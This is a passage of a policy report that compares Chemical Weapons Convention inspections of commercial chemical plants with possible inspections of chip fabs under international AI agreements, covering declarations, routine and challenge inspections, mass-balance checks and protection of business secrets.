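# Chemical Weapons Convention Industry Inspections as a Model for Inspecting Chip Fabs

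## Chemical plants, chip fabs and the reason to compare them

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons. Since it entered into force on 29 April 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty, have regularly visited commercial chemical plants to check what governments have declared about them. Most of these plants belong to private firms, which make plastics, dyes, pesticides and medicines and have trade secrets to protect.

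Some researchers who favour international limits on artificial intelligence want similar visits to semiconductor fabs, the plants that make chips on silicon wafers. The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips that very few firms can make, and a state that had agreed to a limit would want proof that fabs in other countries were keeping to it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include fab inspections, but no international fab inspections exist. We therefore have to infer how they would go from other industries, and the chemical industry is an obvious place to start.

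The comparison is far from perfect, because chemical inspectors mostly confirm that something forbidden is absent, while fab inspectors would mostly count something legal.

### What the treaty bans and why it reaches ordinary factories

The first article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *General Obligations*, commits each member state never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. Each state must also destroy any it owns. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) puts the chemical weapons declared by member states at 72,304 tons. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. But the OPCW could never confirm that Syria had declared all its weapons, and it documented numerous chemical attacks there after Syria joined. Four states remain outside the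 treaty: Egypt, Israel (which signed but never ratified), North Korea and South Sudan.

Now that the known stockpiles are gone, the remaining task is largely to prevent new weapons, which involves civilian industry because some chemicals used as weapons also have commercial uses. Armies used phosgene, for example, in the First World War as a choking agent, a gas that makes the lungs fill with fluid. Chemical firms now produce it as a starting material for polyurethanes and polycarbonate resins, two of the many uses listed in the OPCW's *Most traded scheduled chemicals 2022* (2022). A treaty that outlawed phosgene would therefore have closed a good part of the plastics industry.

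The convention instead bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a toxic chemical, or a precursor for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine. The type and quantity must also fit the purpose, so a laboratory that needs a few grams of a poison for research cannot justify holding a tonne. This test, usually called the general purpose criterion, covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet invented.

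Because inspectors cannot see a purpose, the treaty's system for industry relies on what they can see, such as tanks, pipes, stocks and paperwork. Each year every member state sends the OPCW a declaration about its relevant plants and chemicals. A government office, the National Authority, collects the figures from firms and later escorts the inspectors. The OPCW's permanent staff, the Secretariat, then picks plants for routine inspections, which check the declaration and do not imply suspicion. The OPCW's *Preventing the Re-Emergence of Chemical Weapons* describes these visits as cooperative events and adds that inspection teams "do not adopt an investigative approach".

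### The three schedules and the plants outside them

The convention sets out the chemicals that states must declare in three lists, called schedules. These are ordered roughly from the most dangerous chemicals, which have the least civilian use, to the least dangerous, which have the most.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Saxitoxin, a poison that cyanobacteria produce, is also on the list, though it is used in medical diagnosis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, applies the Convention to American firms. According to its *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, companies must normally notify BIS 45 days before importing or exporting a Schedule 1 chemical, but three days' notice is enough for five milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical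 use.

Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes and is also a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry does make in bulk, such as phosgene and triethanolamine. Triethanolamine is an ingredient of soaps and cosmetics, but it could also be used to make nitrogen mustard, another blister agent.

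The fourth group is defined by the plant rather than by a list of chemicals. An "other chemical production facility", or OCPF, makes unlisted organic chemicals, such as acetone, above a set tonnage. The concern is the plant rather than its current product, since a site with the right reactors and pipework might switch to more dangerous chemicals. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that expect a visit, gives "their versatile production capabilities" as the reason the treaty covers these plants. Of the four groups, this one has the most in common with chip fabs, where the concern is also what general-purpose equipment could make next.

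### How a fab turns wafers into chips

A leading-edge logic fab makes processors (the chips that calculate) with the smallest features the industry can print. Production begins with a blank wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each wafer that enters the line is one wafer start, and wafer starts per month are the common measure of how busy a fab is.

The fab then builds the chips in layers. For a typical layer, a machine first deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats it with resist, a substance that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist. Developing then removes the resist from some areas, and an etching machine cuts away the film there. At some stages, another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, which gives the transistors, the tiny switches in the chip, their properties. The fab strips off the remaining resist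 and begins the next layer. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) lists these same stages, followed by packaging.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and each must line up with the one below to within nanometres, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines. ASML puts the number of steps in the hundreds on that page and in the thousands in another article, presumably because the two define a step differently. The process takes months, so an inspector who came for a day would find a building full of half-finished wafers. Robots carry them from machine to machine through air about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Some chips on every wafer still fail, from dust or other causes, and the share that work is called the yield.

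The pattern comes from a photomask, or reticle, which is a plate that carries the blueprint of one layer. A complete chip design therefore needs a set of masks. The lithography machine shines light through a mask, and, as ASML explains, the optics shrink the image and print it on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, repeating this until the wafer is full.

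Masks matter for inspection because the product depends on them far more than on the machines. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, is a foundry. It manufactures designs that belong to customers such as Nvidia and AMD, which own no fabs. Much of the equipment that prints phone processors can print AI chips with a different set of masks and some adjustment.

### Memory, packaging and the few firms that do the work

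An AI accelerator, the specialised chip package used to train and run AI models, needs memory that can feed data to its processor fast enough. That memory comes from a different kind of plant, which makes DRAM, the working memory found in any computer. A memory plant uses the same basic cycle of film, resist, light and etching, but it prints a very regular pattern of billions of identical cells, each of which stores one bit as a small electric charge. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the manufacturer thins finished DRAM chips, runs vertical connections through them and bonds them into a stack. Unlike a foundry, a memory maker designs its own products, so an inspector would see fewer designs there.

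An accelerator is finished only when packaging joins its processor and memory. The leading method, TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process, places the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which gives shorter and denser connections than ordinary packaging can. Before this step, the processor and the memory stacks are separate products from different plants, quite possibly in different countries.

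Very few companies do any of this. Koopmanschap and Barten say TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest layers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) how much of each component goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips.

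| Component | Main makers | Share taken by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Roughly 80–85% once TSMC had expanded capacity in 2025 |

Close to nine-tenths of leading-edge logic wafers went to phones, personal computers, networking equipment and uses other than AI. An inspector in a logic fab would therefore see mostly products that no AI agreement is likely to cover, and would have to pick out the ones that it does. In an HBM stacking line or a CoWoS plant, almost everything would be relevant. The gap should narrow, since Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing share of advanced logic as new accelerators move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. The estimates leave out Chinese chip designers, so they somewhat understate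 AI's total share, and an agreement that included China would have to reach plants beyond those in the table.

### What a fab inspector would have to check

An agreement on AI chips could take many forms, but whatever a state declared about a fab would probably come down to four claims.

1. The declared output is true. If the declaration gives a number of AI chips for the year, the fab made that number.
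2. The fab made no undeclared AI chips, whether on wafers missing from the records or under the name of some other product.
3. Capacity is as declared. A fab with idle machines, or with an extra hall that nobody mentioned, could raise output quickly after the inspectors left.
4. The chips carry the features that the agreement requires, for instance a circuit that reports where the chip is.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe fab inspections as a way to determine how many chips a plant produces and to confirm that the chips conform to any agreed hardware rules. These purposes correspond to the first and last claims. The other two claims come from considering how a state might cheat even if its declared figures were accurate.

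For both OCPFs and Schedule 3 plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets as the particular aim of a visit "the verification of the absence of any Schedule 1 chemical". Inspectors at both also check that activities match the declaration, but an OCPF declares its total output of unlisted organic chemicals only as under 1,000 tonnes, between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000. A plant that made 1,500 tonnes and a plant that made 9,000 would therefore report the same range. That is precise enough for checking whether anyone has been making nerve agent, but in an agreement that capped the number of AI chips, a sixfold uncertainty would make the declaration worthless.

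Schedule 2 plants are the exception. Part VII of the same *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires inspectors to look for Schedule 1 chemicals there, check the declared levels of production, processing and consumption, and make sure that nobody has diverted Schedule 2 chemicals to weapons. So the OPCW has experience checking quantities of a legal product. These checks are a smaller part of the treaty's work in industry than the search for forbidden substances, but they are more useful as a model for fabs.

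The second claim on the list, that there are no undeclared AI chips, is also a claim about absence, but the evidence for it would be of another kind. A chemist can take a sample from a pipe and find traces of a compound that should not be there. An undeclared accelerator is physically the same as a declared one, made on the same machines from the same materials, so no test of the chip alone can show whether it was declared. The inspector would again have to count, comparing what is in the building with a set of accounts.

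Inspectors also need more than a wafer count to work out how many working chips a fab makes. That number is roughly wafer starts times chips per wafer times yield. If an inspector confirms the first two figures exactly but takes yield on trust, a fab that declares a yield of 60 percent and achieves 65 will have about 8 percent more working chips than it reports. Yet yield is one of a fab's process secrets, along with the recipes, tool settings and materials that let it make chips others cannot, and a firm would be reluctant to disclose it.

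## How a chemical plant is declared and inspected

The rules for declaring and inspecting chemical plants are in the Verification Annex, a technical part of the treaty that binds states as firmly as the main articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The OPCW's edition of the treaty, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, includes the full annex. Several National Authorities have also written guides for firms or for the officials who escort inspectors. These guides are better sources on what happens during an inspection, which is sometimes milder than what the annex permits.

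### The thresholds

A state must declare a listed chemical only if the yearly quantity reaches a set threshold, and routine inspections usually begin at a higher threshold.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration above (per year) | 100 g; no minimum at a state's main facility or its facility for protective work | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
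| Inspection above (per year) | Any declared facility | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one such chemical at one plant |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours before arrival in the country (72 for a first visit) | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site |
| Maximum length | None set | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
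| Facility agreement | Yes | Yes, unless both sides agree to do without | Only if the state asks | Only if the state asks |
| Yearly limit per state | None | None | Shared with OCPFs: 3 plus 5% of declared sites, at most 20 | Shared with Schedule 3 |

Schedule 1 facilities are small. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It normally makes them at a single facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. One more facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work, and others may make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to be declared.

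Schedule 2 has three thresholds because some of its chemicals are much more dangerous than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* applies the lowest to BZ, a drug that armies once developed to incapacitate people. The middle one covers amiton, a nerve agent, and PFIB, a poisonous gas. The highest covers the rest, including thiodiglycol. A firm that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must report it, but that is normally too little to trigger a routine inspection.

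The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to processing and consumption as well as production, so they can cover an ink maker that buys all its thiodiglycol. The Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production, so a plastics firm that buys phosgene but makes none has no plant to declare under that schedule. A Schedule 2 plant is liable to inspection if it passed the threshold in any of the last three calendar years or expects to pass it in the next, so it cannot easily avoid inspection by standing idle for a year. For an OCPF, only the previous year counts.

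### Exact figures and tonnage ranges

A firm's reporting duties depend on which schedule a chemical is listed in. For each Schedule 2 chemical, Part VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex requires the total amount that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year. It also requires each plant's production capacity, the purpose of the work and, for exports, the countries involved. The state sends this information within 90 days of the end of the year.

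A second declaration, due 60 days before each year begins, gives the quantities expected that year and the periods when the work will take place. If a firm later plans additional activity, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. A similar rule for chips would require a fab to give notice before it switched a line from phone processors to AI accelerators, and the capacity figure would help inspectors judge whether the fab could suddenly raise its output.

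For Schedule 3, the treaty allows the quantity of each chemical at each site to be declared as one of five ranges: 30 tonnes (the threshold) to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or over 100,000.

The state must still supply national totals for production, imports and exports of each Schedule 3 chemical. A national production total hides each firm's output if the country has many producers, but would presumably reveal it if there is only one.

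OCPF declarations are even vaguer. The state lists the site's owner, address, main activities and approximate number of relevant plants, and picks one of the three broad ranges for total output. It need not name the individual chemicals. Plants that make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine get closer attention because these elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas. For each of these plants, the state declares a separate output range, the lowest being under 200 tonnes and the highest above 10,000.

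Schedule 1 is at the other extreme. A state's main facility must report how much it made and by what method, how much it used and for what, every shipment and its recipient, the most it stored at any time, and the amount left at the end of the year. It must also supply diagrams and an inventory of its equipment, and the state must announce changes 180 days ahead. That is about as much as an inspector could want to know about a fab, but the treaty requires it only of facilities that make a few kilograms of something with almost no market, while firms with competitors can report ranges instead.

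### How the OPCW chooses a site

Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold receives an initial inspection, within a year if the site is new. The inspectors assess how much risk the site poses. They consider how toxic the chemicals are, how much of the chemicals and their raw materials the site usually stores, what the plants could produce, and how easily someone could convert the site to make toxic chemicals and fill weapons with them. The Secretariat uses this assessment to decide how often to return, and it must keep the timing of its visits unpredictable.

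The Secretariat randomly selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection, using software that weights the selection. One weight spreads inspections fairly around the world, and another reflects what the Secretariat knows about each site. For OCPFs, the annex adds a third weight based on proposals from member states. According to the UK government's guide, the selection also takes account of whether and when a site was last inspected. In British experience, Schedule 2 sites are inspected every three or four years, but the guide gives no figure for Schedule 3 sites or OCPFs.

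No Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or OCPF site may receive more than two routine inspections a year under the rules for its category, but the limit per state matters more. A country with 100 Schedule 3 and OCPF sites can receive at most eight inspections a year across all of them. The ceiling of 20 inspections takes effect at 340 sites, and the maximum share of sites inspected keeps falling as the number of sites grows. In a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors could visit at most 2 percent of them each year. If every site were equally likely to be chosen, the average wait between visits would be at least 50 years.

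Random selection may still deter cheating, since nobody knows who is next, but it suits an industry with thousands of sites. Leading-edge chipmaking has so few sites that inspectors could probably visit all of them every year, and an agreement that copied the chemical treaty's limit would needlessly give up that advantage.

### A Schedule 2 inspection from notice to report

If a plant in Britain makes thiodiglycol, an inspection begins when the Secretariat's Director-General notifies the British government, at least 48 hours before the team reaches the site. The notice names the site, the inspectors and the airport where they will land, and the government has one hour to acknowledge it. Britain can no longer object to anyone on the team, because states must object to inspectors on the standing list before they receive notice of an inspection.

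The National Authority telephones the firm as soon as the notice arrives. Procedures differ slightly in other countries. In Singapore, officials make a preparatory visit to the plant after receiving the notice, according to Singapore Customs' *Inspections*. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for the firm's consent and seeks an administrative warrant if the firm refuses.

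#### Arrival and briefing

An inspection team usually has two to four members, or up to six if it intends to take samples. In Britain, two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down normally meet and escort the inspectors. The inspectors hand over their mandate, the Director-General's signed instructions for the visit. The escorts check the team's passports and compare its equipment with the OPCW's approved list.

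The state then has 12 hours to get everyone to the site. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an older escort-officer training manual from India's National Authority for the CWC, lists Delhi as the only point of entry, so an Indian escort may have to cross much of the country in that time.

At the site, a company representative briefs the team for up to three hours, though the UK government advises that one hour is usually enough. The briefing covers the site's layout and history, the basis of its declaration, safety rules and anything the firm regards as confidential. Its quality matters because the declaration does not describe the manufacturing process, so the inspectors arrive knowing little about it. They also get their own room, which they lock and seal whenever they leave.

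#### Plan and plant tour

The team next proposes an inspection plan, which lists the areas it wants to see and in what order, and agrees on it with the firm and the escorts. If the site is large, the inspectors may first take a quick tour, which Americans call a "windshield tour", to help them draw up the plan.

In the physical inspection, inspectors follow the chemical's path through the plant. Under the annex, they may look at the places where raw materials arrive, the pipes and valves that feed the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the control equipment, the lines to storage, and the areas for waste and substandard product. They may not operate anything themselves, but they can ask staff to do so. Staff also take any photographs, and each side keeps a copy.

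Inspectors can interview employees with a government representative present. The representative may object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists it is relevant, the team submits it to the state in writing. The inspectors can record a refusal to answer in their report.

Inspectors also look for things that have little to do with the declared chemical. The British guide advises firms to have ready the number and size of their corrosion-resistant reactors, and details of vapour filters, gas detectors, high-security fencing and the medicines in the first-aid room. A plant that secretly handled nerve agents would probably need more of these than one that only made an ink ingredient, so finding them could be evidence of undeclared work. Fab inspectors would have fewer such clues, since a logic fab needs little special equipment to make AI chips.

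#### Records and mass balance

After the tour the inspectors sit down with the firm's books. For a Schedule 2 site they check the last three calendar years and the current year up to the day of the visit. Their main tool is a mass balance, which rests on the fact that a chemical cannot vanish:

*opening stock + production + purchases = use on site + sales + waste and losses + closing stock*

Suppose our plant began the year with 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol and made 300 more. It used 40 tonnes, sold 250 and recorded 5 as waste and losses. It should then have 25 tonnes left. If the stock records show 15, the firm has to explain where the other 10 tonnes went.

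To get the figures for the sum, inspectors compare production logs with invoices, delivery notes, customs records and stock counts. To hide a diversion, a firm would have to falsify several sets of documents consistently, and some of them would have counterparts at its customers or suppliers. This step of the visit would carry over to a fab most directly, with inspectors accounting for wafers instead of tonnes of chemicals. Wafers would be easier to account for in one respect, because they can be counted in whole numbers, while the contents of a tank have to be measured.

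#### Sampling

The annex requires inspectors to take samples at Schedule 2 sites to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. According to the British guide, however, sampling happens only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. If the team wants a sample, plant staff draw it while the inspectors watch, and the state may keep a duplicate. Analysis takes place on site where possible, in a laboratory of about 20 square metres. If a sample has to leave the country, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must analyse it.

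#### Findings and report

The inspection may last up to 96 hours, not counting the briefings, and both sides can agree to extend it. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes up its preliminary findings. The firm and the escorts read a draft and can suggest corrections. The team leader signs the final version, and a government representative countersigns to acknowledge its contents. Before the inspectors leave, the British escorts make sure that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking any documents without the firm's consent.

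The final report usually arrives from The Hague about two weeks later. The inspected state may attach comments, and the Director-General must receive the report and any comments within 30 days of the inspection. American firms get at least seven working days to comment, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716* (2014) and the surrounding text.

The OPCW grades the discrepancies it finds rather than passing or failing a plant. The state corrects small errors, such as an outdated company name, in its next declaration. A badly wrong production figure or an undeclared plant becomes an "issue requiring further attention", and the state has to correct its declaration. The most serious grade is an "uncertainty". The OPCW may record one without proof that a firm diverted anything, if missing records prevent a mass balance or if inspectors did not get enough access to rule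 out Schedule 1 chemicals. An uncertainty casts doubt on whether the state as a whole is complying, and a British firm that caused one could face prosecution.

### The one-day visit to an OCPF

If the plant had made acetone instead, the firm would have had five days' notice and the inspection could have lasted no more than 24 hours. The inspection would have followed the same sequence of briefing, tour, records and report, but the inspectors would have had weaker powers.

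At a Schedule 2 site, the annex requires the state to provide access to records, as appropriate, to show that production matches the declaration. At an OCPF, inspectors see records only where they and the state agree that this would help. They normally check only the previous year, and they need only confirm that total output falls within the declared range. They may take samples, but they need the state's consent to send any to an outside laboratory. The state also has an explicit right to manage access even to the plants being inspected, limiting what inspectors see as long as the state shows compliance in some other way.

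India's manual describes the OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour". The report template that the UK government reproduces for firms has one column for what the state declared and another for what the inspectors verified. The technical entries are the site's product codes, its production range and the number of plants of each type. Inspectors must also record whether Schedule 1 chemicals are absent. A team can check all this in a day, but it would learn very little about how much the site produces.

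Using the OCPF visit as the model for fabs is a problem because the tools for checking a quantity are in the Schedule 2 visit, which also gives inspectors four times as long. Firms would no doubt prefer the OCPF visit because it is the lighter procedure.

### Plants, plant sites and what inspectors may enter

The treaty divides a chemical works into three levels. A unit is the set of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a relatively self-contained area or building with one or more units and its own supporting facilities, such as storage and a control laboratory. A plant site is one or more plants under a single operational control, including shared facilities such as offices, workshops, research laboratories, waste treatment and warehouses.

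These definitions determine where an inspector may go. Every routine inspection focuses on the declared plant. To see another part of the plant site, inspectors generally need a reason, such as a pipe that leads to an unexplained building. At a Schedule 2 site, the state must then grant access under the facility agreement or, if there is none, under the rules of managed access. At a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF, inspectors and the state must agree on the extent of access. A routine inspection gives inspectors no right to enter anywhere outside the plant site.

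The boundary of the declared area need not follow the fence. Several companies may share one industrial park, or a company may declare only part of its land. In such cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security recommends giving the declared area a different name from the whole complex, so that inspectors know before they arrive that the fence is not the boundary. It also expects firms to explain the boundary to the American escorts beforehand. This avoids disputes when inspectors arrive, but it leaves the firm and its government to draw the initial boundary.

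A facility agreement, which is a standing agreement between the OPCW and the state about one site, settles many of these questions in advance. It is based on a model text that the member states have approved. For Schedule 2 sites, inspectors draft the agreement during the initial inspection, and the two sides have 90 days after that inspection to conclude it. The agreement specifies how often and how intensively inspectors will inspect the site and the detailed procedures they will follow. According to India's manual, such agreements should also set out which areas are open to inspectors, how they may take samples and consult records, and where confidential papers stay.

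Chipmakers often build several fabs next to each other, so an agreement on chips would need definitions at least as careful as the convention's. If it treated each fab as a "plant" and the campus as a "plant site", inspectors could follow wafers from one building to the next. Treating each building as a separate site would let a manager rightfully refuse them entry to the one next door. Packaging would need separate treatment either way, since it is often done at another site by another company.

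### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only what a state has declared. If a member state suspects a violation, it can demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, declared or not. No state has ever demanded one, so the procedure has been used only in exercises.

The requesting state sends its request simultaneously to the Director-General and the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee of 41 member states. The state must identify the site and the part of the treaty at issue, and supply the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

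The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council can do so only on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping the inspection takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the remaining 39 members would have to vote against the inspection, so nine members could ensure it goes ahead by not voting against it. A state with powerful friends would find it much harder to block an inspection this way than if a majority had to approve it.

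The accused state has more influence once the team arrives. No citizen of either country may serve on the team, though the accuser can send an observer if the accused agrees. The request includes a perimeter around the suspected site. If the accused state rejects it, it must propose another that encloses all of the original. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, and the two sides may then negotiate over the perimeter for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, the accused state's perimeter is used.

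The accused state must let inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their landing. With the 12 hours' notice, an undeclared site could have five days to prepare, the same as an OCPF before a routine visit. Within 12 hours of the landing, the state must start recording all vehicles that leave, to limit what the site can do in that time. The inspectors take over this monitoring when they reach the perimeter. They may look inside departing vehicles, subject to managed access, but the annex exempts people and their private cars. Someone could therefore carry out many chips in a briefcase, although drums of nerve agent would be hard to remove this way.

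Access is faster at declared plants with scheduled chemicals. The state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the inspectors enter after a briefing of no more than three hours. If there is a facility agreement, they have unimpeded access within its limits. Otherwise, they negotiate what they may see. If the state refuses full access to a building, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means.

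The inspection may last up to 84 hours, and the final report is due within 30 days after it ends. The report covers the facts and how well the inspected state cooperated, and it goes to every member state. The Executive Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it must consider making the accusing state pay some of the cost.

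## How the rules protect business secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects business secrets in two ways. Managed access limits what inspectors see at a site. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex and a long policy document govern what inspectors may record, where they may keep it and whom they may tell. Fabs would need both protections, because a chipmaker could hide its recipes from inspectors but would struggle to hide its yield.

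### Managed access

Negotiators wrote the rules of managed access for challenge inspections, in which the accused state has most reason to fear spying. The state must allow as much access as it can, taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and any constitutional protection of property. It may still shield equipment and information that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The OPCW's edition of the treaty gives examples of what the state may do:

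- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computers and switch off instruments that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
- ask inspectors to pick a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building, instead of seeing them all;
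- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The restriction on samples matters because a full analysis could reveal a firm's solvents, additives and impurities. If inspectors set their instrument to report only matches with a library of scheduled chemicals, they can check a sample for sarin without learning what else is in it.

Random selection protects most of a site while still giving inspectors a chance of catching a cheat. Suppose a site has 20 similar storerooms and the inspectors may choose five at random, leaving the other 15 private. A firm that hides something in one storeroom has a one-in-four chance of being caught, and using two storerooms raises the chance to about 45 percent. The method suits sites with many similar rooms or containers, such as a fab with thousands of wafers in identical carriers.

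A state that covers an object or closes a room must make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room is unrelated to the suspected violation. The annex suggests lifting part of a cover, or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It also forbids states to use managed access to hide a violation. But nobody on site can overrule a state that offers too little, so the inspectors can only describe the problem in their report.

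Managed access also applies to routine inspections of OCPFs and, where there is no facility agreement, to the parts of a Schedule 2 site outside the declared plant. The rules for Schedule 3 do not mention it, but the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) gives every inspected state a general right to protect confidential information as it sees fit, provided it still demonstrates compliance. A Schedule 3 firm can therefore ask its government to let it cover a control panel too.

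National Authorities give firms practical advice on applying these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells American firms to identify their secrets before the inspectors arrive, because officials will treat information as confidential business information only if the firm has identified it. The Bureau suggests blacking out irrelevant parts of records and planning routes that avoid sensitive areas. It also suggests that firms "hide in place", leaving sensitive equipment where it is and drawing no attention to it. This depends on inspectors not recognising the equipment, so it would be a poor defence in a fab, where useful inspectors would probably be former process engineers.

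### A hidden catalyst and a blank screen

An OCPF might make a fluorine-containing ingredient for pesticides. Its advantage over competitors might be its catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction, along with the temperatures and feed rates shown on the control-room screens. The inspectors need to know whether the plant makes any Schedule 1 chemical and whether its output falls in the declared range, but not what the catalyst is or how hot the reactor runs.

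At the opening briefing, the firm tells the team that one vessel and the control screens are sensitive. Staff have already covered the vessel and the labels on the catalyst drums, logged off the screens, and taken the recipe sheets out of the control room.

During the tour, the inspectors follow the pipes to the covered vessel, which feeds a corrosion-resistant reactor. The vessel could hold a catalyst or a precursor for a nerve agent, so the firm has to offer other evidence. Staff might lift one side of the cover to show that the vessel holds only a few dozen litres and has a single outlet, to the reactor. They might also draw a sample and let the team test it for scheduled chemicals only. If the test finds none, the firm has answered the inspectors' question without revealing the catalyst.

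The blank screen is a harder problem because it hides the production history as well as the temperatures. The team could use that history to check whether the plant made something else last month. The firm could print a list of batches with dates and tonnages and black out the recipe columns. If the state agrees to a records check, which it does not have to do at an OCPF, the inspectors could compare the list with stock and sales records.

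The inspectors cannot force the firm to do any of this. If it refuses, they may have to report that they could not rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW would then record an "uncertainty", its most serious grade of finding, and the firm would have to explain itself to its own government.

The firm in this example can protect its secret because inspectors can answer their questions without it. A fab could black out its recipes in the same way, but managed access cannot hide its yield, because inspectors can calculate it from the figures they come to check. Suppose they confirm that a fab started 10,000 wafers with room for 60 AI chips each, and that those wafers produced 390,000 working chips. The yield is then 390,000 out of 600,000, or 65 percent. The fab would have to trust the inspectors to keep that number confidential.

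### What may leave the site

Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs, and inspectors may not record anything irrelevant that they happen to see. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Photographs, plans and other documents that are useful only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there until the next visit.

Member states set out the detailed rules in a confidentiality policy, which they adopted in 1997 and have since amended. The OPCW (2017) version defines information broadly enough to include samples and the dust on a filter. Because even inspectors' clothes could carry information away, a state may ask inspectors to clean their equipment, change their clothes or leave personal belongings outside a sensitive area. If an instrument may have picked up something confidential, the two sides can seal it and send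 it to the Secretariat for cleaning while a state representative watches. As a last resort, the instrument stays at the plant.

The inspected state receives a list and copies of the documents and data that the team has gathered. Anything not included in them counts as irrelevant, and the inspectors must return it or destroy it under the state's supervision. Inspectors may not take anything the state regards as confidential off the site unless the state consents or has received a copy.

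Under the policy, the state cannot keep information out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors still maintain, after full consultation, that it bears on compliance. Without this rule, a state could call an awkward production figure a trade secret and have it removed.

These procedures depend partly on the inspectors' good faith. Inspectors have much the same protection as diplomats, so the host state may not search their papers or stop them from sending coded messages to headquarters. Officials can check the team's equipment when it enters and leaves the country, but rules about copies can't stop inspectors from remembering details such as a temperature.

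Keeping sensitive records at the plant would appeal to chipmakers. Inspectors could read a fab's wafer accounts on site, confirm that they matched the declaration and lock them up again. But nobody could then compare those accounts with records from other plants. Someone would need figures from both a fab and a packaging plant in one place to find chips that went missing between them.

### How the OPCW classifies and stores information

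The Secretariat classifies confidential information at one of three levels, based on how much harm a leak could do to the treaty, a state or a firm.

| Classification | Harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished information about production processes |
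| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Process diagrams, site photographs, sample results, lists of customers and what each one bought |

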